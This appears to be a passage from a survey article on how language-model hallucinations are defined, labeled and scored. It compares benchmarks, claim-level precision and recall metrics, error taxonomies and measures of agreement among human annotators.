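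These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because each altered output contained one planted error of a known kind. GPT-4o, without special training for the task, scored only 63.1% on the same yes-or-no test. But on a different set of responses, which real models had written to general requests, GPT-4o scored 81.3%, slightly above the detector's 79.9%.

### The case for a separate flag

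The best argument for the broad definition is that users care about getting what they asked for. An accurate list of Portuguese explorers is no use to someone who needs Spanish ones. Hao and colleagues are right that a test limited to factual accuracy will miss this failure. That is a reason to measure instruction breaches, but not to call them hallucinations. The InstructGPT form measured them with separate boxes for the task and for any stated constraint.

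Faithfulness to a source also differs from obedience to an instruction. A source contains claims, so it can support or contradict the claims in an output. "Summarize this in 100 words" is a request, which is neither true nor false. A 120-word summary disobeys it but does not contradict it the way a summary with the date 1834 contradicts a passage that gives 1843.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the two failures may have a common cause. They say a model writing a long response pays too little attention to the earlier text, which can lead it to stop following the instruction as well as depart from the source. Liu and colleagues instead separate errors by cause. They limit "hallucination" to errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. If the picture is right but the model chooses a poor plan or action, they call it a planning error. They also exclude cases where the model may represent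 its own uncertainty internally but sounds confident because of its training or prompt. These distinctions could help developers fix a model, but, as with wrong answers, the output alone rarely shows which cause applies.

There is a practical reason to flag missed instructions and hallucinations separately, whatever causes them. Suppose two models each write 100 summaries. The first exceeds the word limit in 22 and invents something in 3 others. The second exceeds the limit in 3 and invents something in 22 others. If both failures count as hallucinations, each model has a hallucination rate of 25%. With separate flags, the rates are 3% and 22%, and a reader can see that the first model is much safer to rely on. Its developer could also catch its main problem with a word count. Kim and colleagues found that most hallucination papers already report a single error rate that doesn't separate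 types of error. Counting missed instructions as hallucinations would make that rate even harder to interpret.

Leaving out a qualification can create a new claim, although supporters of the narrow definition are usually right that an omission adds nothing. Suppose an article reports that a drug shrank tumors in mice, and the summary says the drug shrinks tumors. The model has only removed words, but readers will think the summary is about people. So a labeler should check whether the source supports what remains, even when the output is shorter than it should be.

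### A poem and a long summary

In output (g) of the Lovelace example, the user asked for a year and the model wrote a poem about engines. Under the broad definition, this is a hallucination. Huang and colleagues would call it instruction inconsistency, and Xu and colleagues would call it task type inconsistency. Under the narrow definition, it is only an instruction breach, unless the poem also makes a false or unsupported claim that the labeler can check.

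If a user set a limit of 100 words and got a correct summary of 120, Xu and colleagues would label the summary a task requirement inconsistency. The label requires the output to agree with the input and with world knowledge in every other respect, so the hallucinations in this category contain no false information. That is hard to reconcile with their general definition of a hallucination as output that seems credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context.

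The Constraint Score can rank an accurate summary below one with an invented quotation. If the requirements are to summarize (3), to cover the article (3) and to stay within 100 words (2), the accurate summary, which is too long, scores 10 × 6/8, or 7.5. A 90-word summary with an invented quotation could score a perfect 10, because none of the requirements mentions accuracy. An evaluator who used this score alone would record a hallucination only in the accurate summary.

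Separate flags, like those on the InstructGPT form, give the opposite and more natural result. But if the model introduces its 120-word summary with "Here is your 100-word summary", it makes a false claim about its own output. A strict labeler could then mark both boxes, even though the word count is the same.

### When a misread instruction leads to invention

Some outputs both misread the instruction and invent content. In one FAITHQA task, the user asks how the first of three articles contradicts the second and is supported by the third, but the third article is missing. GPT-4o summarizes all three anyway and explains how the missing one supports the first. It misreads the request by assuming the third article is there, and it makes up the article's contents.

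Both definitions count this as a hallucination, the broad one because the model misinterpreted the request and the narrow one because nothing supports the summary of the third article. Even if what the summary says about the world happens to be true, it is false as a description of the article, because there is no third article. In a breakdown of failures by subject, this kind of invention accounted for between 81% and 95% of GPT-4o's failures.

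The Constraint Score drops surprisingly little when an answer describes a nonexistent article. When GPT-4o was asked to summarize three articles but one was missing, its average score was 7.60, although only 6% of its answers were perfect. The other 94% must therefore have averaged about 7.4, compared with about 6.8 for its imperfect stories by the same calculation. An answer that describes a nonexistent article can still satisfy most of the other requirements, so it loses fewer points than a story that breaks several rules of style.

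Sometimes the model made up the missing article but labeled it hypothetical. Hao and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the model should have pointed out that the article was missing and either asked for it or declined. But the label keeps readers from being misled about where the information came from, so a labeler using the narrow definition could reasonably mark only an instruction breach.

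In the translation example from Huang and colleagues, the model answered the question instead of translating it, which added a fact that the input does not support. Because translation is normally a closed-domain task, "Paris" would count as a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion even if no category for instruction inconsistency existed. It would not count as one under the factual-correctness criterion, because Paris is the capital of France.

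HalluScore avoids this problem by labeling any misread question as a faithfulness hallucination, but that label doesn't distinguish misreadings that lead to made-up claims from those that lead to true but irrelevant replies. A labeler can distinguish them by making two separate judgments, first recording whether the model did what the user asked, then checking the claims in the output as if the model had understood the request. The invented article fails both checks, while the poem and the long summary fail only the first.

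## How can answers to open-ended instructions be labeled?

If the user had asked for a poem about engines, output (g) would have followed the instruction, but a labeler would still need to decide whether it contained a hallucination. Every line goes beyond the instruction, as in the story about a wise frog, so the labeler can't decide on that basis alone. The labeler also can't separate a core answer from added information, because a poem doesn't answer a question. Advertisements and lists of ideas raise the same problem, because the user wants the model to supply something new.

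### What the task allows a model to invent

OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's labelers include two examples about email. In one, the user supplies an email and asks for a polite reply, and the output should not assume "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend." In the other, the user asks for an email to Socrates, and the output can make up a context.

Both outputs add details that aren't in the prompt. The reply will go to a real person under the user's name, and the user may be free this weekend. But the user can't have real plans with Socrates, so the model has to invent a reason for writing. OpenAI told labelers to accept extra context only if it was "an implied part of the task", with an exception for things like facts about the world.

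This suggests a test for open-ended instructions, which is whether the task licensed the invention. An invention is licensed if the user asked the model to make something up, either openly or by implication. It is unlicensed if the user would take it as a fact about the world, about the supplied material or about themselves. The table applies the test to four requests:

| Request | Licensed | Not licensed |
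|---|---|---|
| A story about a wise frog | The frog's name, its pond and everything it does | Very little, unless the user fixed some of the facts |
| A short biography of Ada Lovelace | The wording and the choice of facts | A degree she never took or a remark she never made |
| An advertisement for a lunchbox, from a supplied description | A slogan and an imagined family breakfast | "Dishwasher-safe", if the description doesn't mention it, or a customer review |
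| Five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career | The ideas | A study that supposedly proves one of them works |

The story and the biography are easy to label, but the other two outputs mix licensed and unlicensed content, so a labeler has to apply the test to each claim. The labeler also can't rely on the type of text. In a biography of an imaginary inventor, every detail is licensed. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for ten science fiction books to read next, which is also a list of suggestions, but every book on it has to exist.

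Some requests don't make clear whether the model may invent details. In another of the sample prompts, the user supplies a message and some bullet points for a reply, and asks the model to write a detailed one. If a bullet point reads "can't come on Saturday" and the model adds that the user's sister is visiting, it may have put a lie in the user's email, even though the user asked for detail. A labeler could reasonably flag this, and the model could have avoided the problem by leaving a blank for the reason.

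OpenAI listed the email examples under helpfulness, not truthfulness. A labeler who noticed the invented excuse would therefore have had reason to lower the quality score, but not necessarily to tick the hallucination box. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* calls creative writing and idea generation a "gray zone", where people may value output they would otherwise call hallucinated. Fewer cases fall into this zone if labelers ask what the task allowed, because they can then accept the invented frog and still reject the invented study.

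### Stories with fixed facts

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the Whiteboard benchmark, which is built around the same distinction. Each prompt fixes some facts and allows certain kinds of invention. For one group of stories, the model receives a sheet of facts, a few strict constraints and a list of permitted characters. It may add sensory detail, dialogue and small actions.

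In a story called "The Broken Compass", visitors must leave a building without panicking while the lights flicker. According to the fact sheet, the marble floor has raised cracks and a character named Priya remembers left and right by touch. One model had Priya feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. The model invented this plan using only details from the sheet. Whiteboard gave the answer a top score for imagination and found no unsupported details.

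In "The Fog Market," a lost pouch of coins must return to its owner. According to the sheet, a character named Otto can identify coins by weight. In one output, Otto can tell from the weight that the coins came from Sima's spice stall, and Sima confirms that the pouch belongs to a regular customer. Whiteboard flagged both claims because nothing on the sheet supports them. They would be harmless in an ordinary story, but they are unlicensed here because the user fixed what Otto can do and the model gave him a new ability to solve the problem.

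Labeling becomes harder when a prompt asks for the consequences of an impossible event. One such prompt supposes that footsteps leave faint glowing marks for one minute and forbids any further magic. One model suggested flooring that changes how visible the glow is and security systems that detect it. Whiteboard gave this output its highest score for violations of logic, on the grounds that the premise doesn't allow for machines that respond to the glow. That score is hard to defend, because the prompt leaves ordinary physics unchanged and a sensitive camera can detect a faint light.

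Tang and colleagues tested 79 models on the same 80 prompts, and two people rated the outputs. The raters judged that the task allowed only about a fifth of the unsupported content (18.7% to 22.8%, depending on the kind). The share would probably be higher for ordinary creative requests, which rarely come with such strict limits.

Models that scored higher for imagination generally scored lower for hallucination on each of the 55 prompts where scores varied enough to test, with a median correlation of −0.63. The researchers conclude that imagination works against hallucination. Part of the relationship may come from the scoring, since a high imagination score requires the model to respect the limits in the prompt. The overall correlation was also much weaker in the human ratings (−0.14) than in the automated scores (−0.41).

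### Choosing a reference when the user supplies none

A request for a biography doesn't permit invented facts, but it also doesn't include a source to check the answer against, so the evaluator has to choose a reference, such as an encyclopedia or the web. Bang and colleagues use the model's own training data, which is the standard in their definition of extrinsic hallucination. They distinguish hallucination from factuality because a standard of truth has to come from outside the model and can be controversial, whereas the training data are specific to each model.

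They also argue that the two problems need different remedies. Abstaining when uncertain will reduce a model's hallucinations but won't add to its knowledge. Supplying the model with additional documents can improve its factuality.

By this standard, a model that repeats a common misconception it learned from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. Bang and colleagues therefore classify TruthfulQA as a test of factuality.

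The training data are no help with licensed invention, since a newly invented frog isn't in them. Bang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that invention can be good in fiction, and their tests cover only requests for information. *HalluLens* has three tasks for extrinsic hallucination:

- **PreciseWikiQA** has 5,000 questions with short answers, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes new questions from Wikipedia for each test, so that developers can't train on them in advance.
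- **LongWiki** has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph in reply, such as a request to describe the effects of a cyclone on the island of Réunion. The evaluator splits each reply into claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about things that do not exist. Some names mix parts of real species or medicine names. Others belong to businesses, events and products that language models made up.

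Bang and colleagues tested thirteen models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the results for five of them. The last two columns show how often each model treated something nonexistent as real.

| Model | Declined a PreciseWikiQA question | Wrong when it answered | LongWiki claims supported | Accepted a mixed name | Accepted a made-up business, event or product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
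| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 71.0% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 56.9% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 45.4% | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 57.0% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 39.5% | 94.7% | 78.0% |

No model did best on everything. GPT-4o had the largest share of supported claims in long answers, but it accepted most of the mixed names. Llama 3.1 405B was the most cautious about nonexistent things, but it declined more than half of the PreciseWikiQA questions, all of which had answers. It answered only 31.6% of all the questions correctly, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer to only about 8% of the questions, the lowest share in the table, because it declined most of them.

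The main difficulty is that evaluators rarely know what a model's training data contain. Developers seldom publish the data, and support for a claim could be anywhere in them. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute because most models have probably trained on it. They also estimate how often a topic appears in the training data by checking how well its Wikipedia page is linked to other pages.

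If an answer is in Wikipedia, a model probably saw it in training, but the model may also have seen a wrong answer elsewhere. Suppose a model gives 1842 as the year of Lovelace's notes because several websites in its training data have that date. Under the researchers' definition, this is not a hallucination, because some part of the training data supports it. PreciseWikiQA would still count it as one, because the answer differs from Wikipedia. In practice, the test measures correctness on facts that the model has probably seen.

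NonExistentRefusal avoids much of this problem, because the training data are unlikely to contain facts about a product that someone has just made up. The label also depends on whether the prompt gives the model license to invent. One prompt is an instruction to describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand, which does not exist. A detailed description is a hallucination, but the same description would be a good answer to "Invent a printer brand and describe its printer."

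### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually contains some true claims and some false ones, so a single yes-or-no label would hide most of the differences between models. LongWiki instead uses a method with four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Discard any that nobody could check.
3. Verify the rest against evidence.
4. Combine the results into a score.

The method began with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) explains that FActScore splits text into "atomic" facts that each contain one piece of information, but that its way of splitting is specific to biographies. SAFE, from 2024, extended the approach to other subjects. It rewrites vague references, so that "she" becomes "Ada Lovelace", and removes irrelevant claims. VeriScore, from the same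 year, extracts only claims that someone could verify and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore in October 2026 to compare five methods of training models to be more factual. Other recent systems change the procedure. *EAVer* (2026) has one model do the whole job in a single run. The model splits the answer into claims, rates its confidence in each and groups claims about the same person or thing. It searches for evidence only if a group contains a claim with medium or low confidence. This saves searches, but a false claim can go unchecked if the model is confident that it is true. *ElementCheck* (2026) verifies whole sentences, since the number of separate pieces grows quickly in long answers.

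Splitting answers into claims seems fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer, 13 were unclear without context, and three others were missing from the list. But when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

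Splitting a sentence into claims can also lose part of its meaning. Bang and colleagues give an example sentence saying that the Japanese Empress's flag has a similar chrysanthemum design that is smaller and sits on a square white background. They split it into three claims, which cover the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape but not the smaller size, so an error about the size would go unnoticed.

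Which claims count as checkable is partly a matter of judgment. Under the annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), "Tesla's Q4 2024 revenue was $25 billion" is verifiable whether or not the figure is right, but "Tesla is very successful" is not. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating everything as checkable can unfairly penalize models for examples and hypothetical cases. An evaluator who scores an advertisement or a list of ideas by checking its claims would also have to discard any details the instruction allowed the model to invent. Otherwise the model would lose points for doing what the user asked, because a web search would find no support for, say, an imagined family breakfast.

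A claim's label depends heavily on where evaluators look for evidence. If the search finds nothing about a true claim, the claim gets the same "unsupported" label as a false one. Amatya and colleagues first checked claims in biographies against web search results, then against the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, and the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points. LongWiki searches several Wikipedia pages instead of one, but it probably also rejects many claims that the wider web would support.

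Two of the researchers also checked 300 of VeriScore's decisions by hand. Where they agreed with each other, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The mistaken rejections make the models look less accurate than they are.

To calculate the score, let T be the number of claims that remain after the second step and S the number that the evidence supports. Precision is the share of claims with support:

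P = S / T

A model could get perfect precision by making one safe claim, so many evaluators also measure recall, which here means how close the answer comes to a target number of supported claims, K:

R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K combines precision (P) and recall (R_K) as 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K). LongWiki sets K to 32, while Amatya and colleagues set it to 20 for biographies.

### One biography and several scores

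Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ada Lovelace and the model writes:

> Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in London, the capital of England. She was Lord Byron's daughter. She studied mathematics at Cambridge and often hummed while she worked. She published her notes on the Analytical Engine in 1843. She was the most inspiring mathematician of her age.

This splits into eight claims. Evidence supports five: the year and place of her birth, London's status, her father, and her notes. The claim about Cambridge is false because she never attended a university. That she is the most inspiring mathematician is an opinion. If no source mentions whether she hummed, that claim could be true or false.

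The precision depends on which of these claims the evaluator counts:

| Treatment | Supported | Counted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 5 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Discard the opinion | 5 | 7 | 71.4% |
| Discard the opinion and the irrelevant claim about London | 4 | 6 | 66.7% |
| Discard the opinion and the claim about humming | 5 | 6 | 83.3% |

The share of unsupported claims ranges from 16.7% to 37.5%, although the biography contains the same false statement in every row. Published methods differ in the same ways. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applied four claim-level scorers to summaries. Some of them divide the number of supported claims by all the claims extracted, one leaves out irrelevant claims, and VeriScore first removes opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels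 each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, but then counts the last three together as not supported. A reader who sees only the combined total can't tell how many of those claims were false.

Discarding the opinion is reasonable, because few readers would take it as a statement of fact. But the claim about humming should count against the model, because a reader would assume that the model had a source for it, and being asked for a biography doesn't justify inventing habits. "Unsupported" is a more accurate label for this claim than "false", and an evaluator who reports unsupported and false claims separately lets readers decide how much each matters.

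Irrelevant claims matter more in real answers than in this example. When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for supported but irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for answers to more general instructions. These figures exclude a method that produced very short answers. They are upper limits because the model that judged relevance wrongly removed many claims.

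Length changes the score as well. The next table compares the biography above, without its opinion, with a one-sentence version and a much longer one:

| Biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815." | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| The biography above | 7 | 5 | 71% | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| A longer biography | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.72 | 0.75 |

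The single sentence scores best on precision, the original biography on F1@5, and the longest biography on F1@20, even though it has twelve unsupported claims. Choosing K therefore means deciding how much the user wanted to read. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K could move the score for identical answers by more than 0.1.

One of the training methods they tested, FAITH, shows the effect of length. It reduced the average biography from 274 words to 3. The trained model had the highest precision of the six they compared, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but its recall was only 0.019. On general instructions, most of its answers contained no checkable claims. The researchers scored these answers as zero, which gave FAITH a precision of 10.1%. Leaving them out would have raised its precision to 78.1%.

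### Separating invented claims from other errors

Claim-level scores usually combine wrong dates, invented events and unverifiable claims about habits. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) separates errors into six types. Trained students marked and classified the errors in three models' answers to 200 requests for information. The table shows each type as a percentage of each model's errors, with examples about the footballer Lionel Messi.

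| Type of error | Example | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: one wrong name, date or similar detail | He was born on June 12 (it was June 24) | 42.7% | 48.6% | 55.7% |
| Relation: a wrong verb or other link | He acquired the club PSG (it acquired him) | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Sentence: evidence contradicts the whole statement | He was never captain of Argentina | 18.9% | 15.7% | 19.9% |
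| Invented: something that does not exist | His famous "airplane kick" | 14.2% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| Subjective: an opinion | He is the best player in the world | 9.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable: a factual claim without evidence either way | He likes to sing for his family | 9.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Mishra and colleagues call all six types hallucinations, which they define as factual errors and unverified statements, judged against relevant web documents. By this definition, 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 70.2% of Llama 2 7B's and 64.9% of Llama 2 70B's contained at least one hallucination. These models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the categories are still useful.

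A claim is invented if the annotator can establish that what it describes does not exist, and unverifiable if the annotator cannot establish whether it is true. For example, a claim about Messi's airplane kick is invented if a search shows that no such kick exists. A claim that he sings to his family is unverifiable because nobody outside the family may know whether he does. Fictional characters and places in creative work do not count as invented, the same exception as in the license test.

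Invented claims were a minority of the errors for all three models, while between 66% and 78% of the errors contradicted evidence about real people, places and events. If an evaluator used "hallucination" only for claims about things that do not exist, most of what these students marked would be ordinary errors.

Opinions and unverifiable claims together made up between 12% and 20% of the errors. Under their rules, the students would flag the humming and the praise in the Lovelace biography as well as the false claim about Cambridge, which matches the strictest row of the earlier table. Flagging the praise makes some sense in a biography, since the user asked for facts, but it wouldn't if the user had asked who the most inspiring mathematician was, because that question asks for an opinion. About 11% of the prompts in InstructGPT's test set asked for opinionated content.

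### Unverifiable additions to image descriptions

Open-ended questions about a picture have a reference, but people can disagree about which answers it supports. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) provides guidelines for labeling these answers. As in SHROOM, which several of the same researchers organized, the guidelines describe a hallucination as text that is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be". Annotators mark the shortest piece of text that someone would have to change or delete, then label it as an invention, a mischaracterization, misread text, a wrong count or another kind of error.

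The guidelines treat a factual addition as a hallucination if nobody could verify it from the image alone. If a photograph shows an ordinary tropical beach, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination even if the photograph was taken there, because nothing in the image shows the country. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The annotator needs outside knowledge to recognize the tower, but the image provides the evidence.

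The same approach applies to people. If an answer calls a man a teacher, annotators mark "teacher" as a hallucination unless the image makes his job very clear, for example by showing him in front of a classroom of students. They can even accept a claim about why someone is sad, such as "He looks sad because he lost his job", if the picture shows his expression, a termination notice and a box of his office belongings. An annotator who misses the notice would mark the sentence as a hallucination, so the label depends partly on what each person sees in the image.

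These rules suit a user who wants to know what a picture shows, such as someone who can't see it, but not a user who wants a story about the same beach, which the model could set in Thailand or anywhere else. The outputs in this dataset answer questions about images, so the annotators did not have to decide how much a model may invent when asked for creative writing.

How annotators should treat doubt is less clear. Mickus and colleagues write in the paper that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty, because expressing it is desirable. Under the guidelines, annotators should still check whether the image supports the underlying claim. For "It might be a beach in Thailand", an annotator who follows the guidelines literally would leave "It might be" unmarked and mark "Thailand".

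## How far do human labelers agree?

A labeling rule is of little use unless two people who apply it to the same output usually choose the same label. Of the 64 human evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, 27 gave no figure for agreement. Of the other 37, they rated agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only 2. They suspect that some teams with low agreement did not report it, possibly because reviewers would hold it against them.

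The published figures also come from very different tasks. HalluScore's annotators compared short answers with verified ones. Reviewers checked subject experts' work for the other Arabic dataset in the Halluscoring competition, described in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026). For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual test, annotators saw an original output next to an edited version and decided whether the edit had introduced a hallucination. Other annotators compared long responses with source documents.

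| Study | Items labeled | Labelers | What counts as a hallucination | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026*, on HalluScore | 14,059 answers from 17 models | Two annotators | An unsupported claim presented as fact | Kappa 0.940 to 0.977, depending on the model |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | 4,000 answers from one model | Experts and reviewers | Any incorrect claim, however minor | Kappa 0.92 |
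| *Halluverse-M^3* | Edited outputs | Two native speakers per language | A clear hallucination introduced by the edit | Average kappa 0.83 |
| Niu and colleagues | 17,790 responses based on documents | Two annotators per response, with degrees in English or a related field | Anything the documents contradict or do not support | 91.8% |
| Niu and colleagues | Spans, meaning the exact words marked | The same annotators | The same rule | 78.8% |

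Labelers agree most when they have the least to decide. If the verified answer is 1851 and the model wrote 1861, almost anyone will notice the mismatch. Comparing an output with its edited version is also fairly easy, because the labeler only has to look at what changed.

### Percentages and kappas

The 91.8% agreement from Niu and colleagues can't be compared directly with HalluScore's kappas, because it includes agreement expected by chance. In the finished dataset, 43.1% of responses are labeled as containing a hallucination. If both annotators flagged responses at that rate, they would agree by chance on 0.431² + 0.569², or about 51%, of responses. Kappa would then be approximately (0.918 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510), or 0.83, close to the 0.808 that Valjakka and colleagues reported.

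The same kappa can correspond to different amounts of disagreement, depending on how often annotators flag answers. The HalluScore annotators reached a kappa of at least 0.94 for every model. They flagged about 26% of GPT-5's 827 answers, and at that rate a kappa of 0.94 means they disagreed on about 19. They flagged about 98% of the answers from Noon, the weakest model. At that rate, annotators would rarely disagree even by chance, so a kappa of 0.94 means they disagreed on only one or two answers.

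### Marking the exact words

Agreement is harder to reach, and to measure, when annotators mark spans, because they can find the same error and mark different words. In one example from Niu and colleagues, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, but gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The model recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the published annotation marks that whole phrase. Another annotator could reasonably mark only the numbers, and a third could mark only "for the best pictures", since the range is right for 3D ultrasounds in general.

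The score also depends on how researchers count a partial match. In output (d) from the Lovelace example, "1843, in Paris," one annotator might mark "in Paris" and another only "Paris". The two spans share five characters and together cover eight. Intersection over union, a common measure, divides the shared characters by the total covered, which gives 0.63. The F1 score divides twice the shared characters by the sum of the two spans' lengths, which gives 10/13, or 0.77. A test that required identical spans would give zero.

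*HalluTruthQA-4K* reports span agreement of 0.83 by intersection over union and 0.88 by F1. Those scores are high for spans, but the reviewers seem to have checked boundaries that the experts had already drawn, and accepting someone else's span is easier than drawing the same one independently.

Disagreement about whether an output contains a hallucination also carries over into the spans annotators mark. In their study of image descriptions, Mickus and colleagues found that agreement at one level improved when they controlled for agreement at the others. For example, annotators who agreed that a hallucination was present were more consistent at the other levels.

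Unclear boundaries affect automated labelers too. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 examples from six datasets that contain human-labeled spans. GPT-5-mini's labels had an F1 of 0.498 when scored by word and 0.691 when scored by sentence. Part of that gap probably comes from cases where the model found the right sentence but marked different words from the annotators.

### Summaries on which detectors disagree

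Most test sets contain many easy outputs, which help keep labelers' agreement high. *FaithBench* left most of them out, on the grounds that detectors can already catch obvious hallucinations. It ran five detectors on summaries from ten models and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge left 750 summaries of 75 passages.

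Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspicious spans. Two or three people worked on each summary. They could choose from three labels:

- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that a reader would accept, such as a true addition.
- **Questionable:** "not clearly a hallucination, classification may differ depending on whom you ask".
- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that is not benign.

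A summary with no marked spans counted as consistent. Otherwise it took the worst label the annotator gave any of its spans, with "questionable" ranked between "benign" and "unwanted". That order is a little odd, because "benign" describes how harmful a claim is, while "questionable" describes how sure people are that anything is wrong.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two labelers. Alpha was 0.749 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when "benign" was added as a third category, and to 0.582 when the third category was "questionable" and "benign" counted as consistent. The first version of *FaithBench*, from 2024, had 660 summaries and gives the same 0.679 for a two-way comparison in which "benign" counted as consistent, so it is unclear which comparison that figure measures.

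These alphas also seem to measure agreement after discussion. The annotators first worked alone, and alpha was sometimes as low as 0. They then met to resolve their disagreements, although the team encouraged them to keep any label they were confident about. The discussion raised agreement considerably. Some of the increase must have come from annotators noticing errors they had missed, but some may have come from persuasion.

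Detectors did badly on these summaries. The best, RAGAS, had a balanced accuracy of 62.31%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on clean ones, so guessing would give 50%. RAGAS used GPT-4o to check each summary piece by piece. GPT-4o scored 56.18% when asked about the whole summary with a simple prompt.

The selection partly explains this, because at least one detector must be wrong whenever two disagree. The scoring also counted benign additions as clean, so a detector that strictly applied the faithfulness criterion would lose points for flagging them. But for nine of the 13 detectors in the error analysis, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labeled consistent.

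### Recording disagreement in the label

*FaithBench* gives borderline cases their own label. Mu-SHROOM, the successor to SHROOM described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), covers answers to factual questions in 14 languages. Instead of a borderline label, it gives each token a soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated, and a hard label, which depends on whether a majority did.

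Suppose six annotators read "1843, in Paris." All six mark "Paris", but only two also mark "in". The soft labels are 1.0 for "Paris" and 0.33 for "in". The hard labels are "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated", which hides that two people marked "in". But a soft label doesn't show why annotators disagreed. A value of 0.5 could mean that half of them drew the boundary elsewhere or that half didn't know the claim was false.

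### Correcting answers instead of marking them

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct the 150 answers in Mu-SHROOM's Chinese test set while changing as little as possible. Each person revised 15 answers, using either Google or GPT-4o to check facts. Four people revised each answer, which gave 600 rewrites. The researchers tracked the edits and counted every deleted token as a hallucination.

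They then compared the deletions with the spans that Mu-SHROOM's annotators had marked. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer that counted as hallucinated, depending on how many people had to agree:

| Agreement required | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| 100% | 30.20 | 156.75 |

Labelers identified more tokens by rewriting than by marking spans at every level, and the totals for rewriting fell less as the requirement became stricter. Average agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking spans. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure for rewriting as 79.61% and does not explain the difference.

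Neither score is corrected for chance, and 0.462 is suspiciously low, since two people who tossed a coin for every token would agree half the time. The calculation may have left out tokens that nobody marked, on which the annotators agreed completely. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, although the table also suggests that the rewriters were more consistent.

Some of that consistency could come from other differences between the two groups. Mu-SHROOM had up to six annotators for each Chinese answer, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. If each person independently catches an error 80% of the time, all four people in a group will catch it 41% of the time, and all six only 26%. Mu-SHROOM's annotators also could check facts only on Wikipedia, while the rewriters had Google or GPT-4o.

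More deleted tokens don't necessarily mean more hallucinations, either. In one example, the model's answer gives *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film as a director, followed by a sentence saying that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant changed the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the participant had to delete the sentence because it no longer fitted the corrected answer. An annotator marking false claims could have left it alone.

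### Why labelers disagree

Some disagreements come from unclear rules. Schmidtová and colleagues quote one definition that gives a score of 0 for "no stuff that is not factual" and 1 if anything is incorrect, with gibberish also scoring 1. Only six of the evaluations they reviewed gave annotators examples. Niu and colleagues had to decide whether a model hallucinates when it writes that a restaurant has no outdoor seating but the data field for outdoor seating is blank. They counted this as a hallucination, because a blank doesn't mean "no", and gave such cases a separate tag. Without that rule, two careful annotators could have disagreed on every such case.

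Unclear rules also make it hard to tell who is right when people and models disagree. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators reviewed cases where language models contradicted the original human labels, and usually sided with the models. The adjudicators also disagreed among themselves. The researchers attribute the conflicts partly to different ideas of what a hallucination is. The comparison may have favored the models because they could give reasons and point to specific words, while the original datasets supplied only labels.

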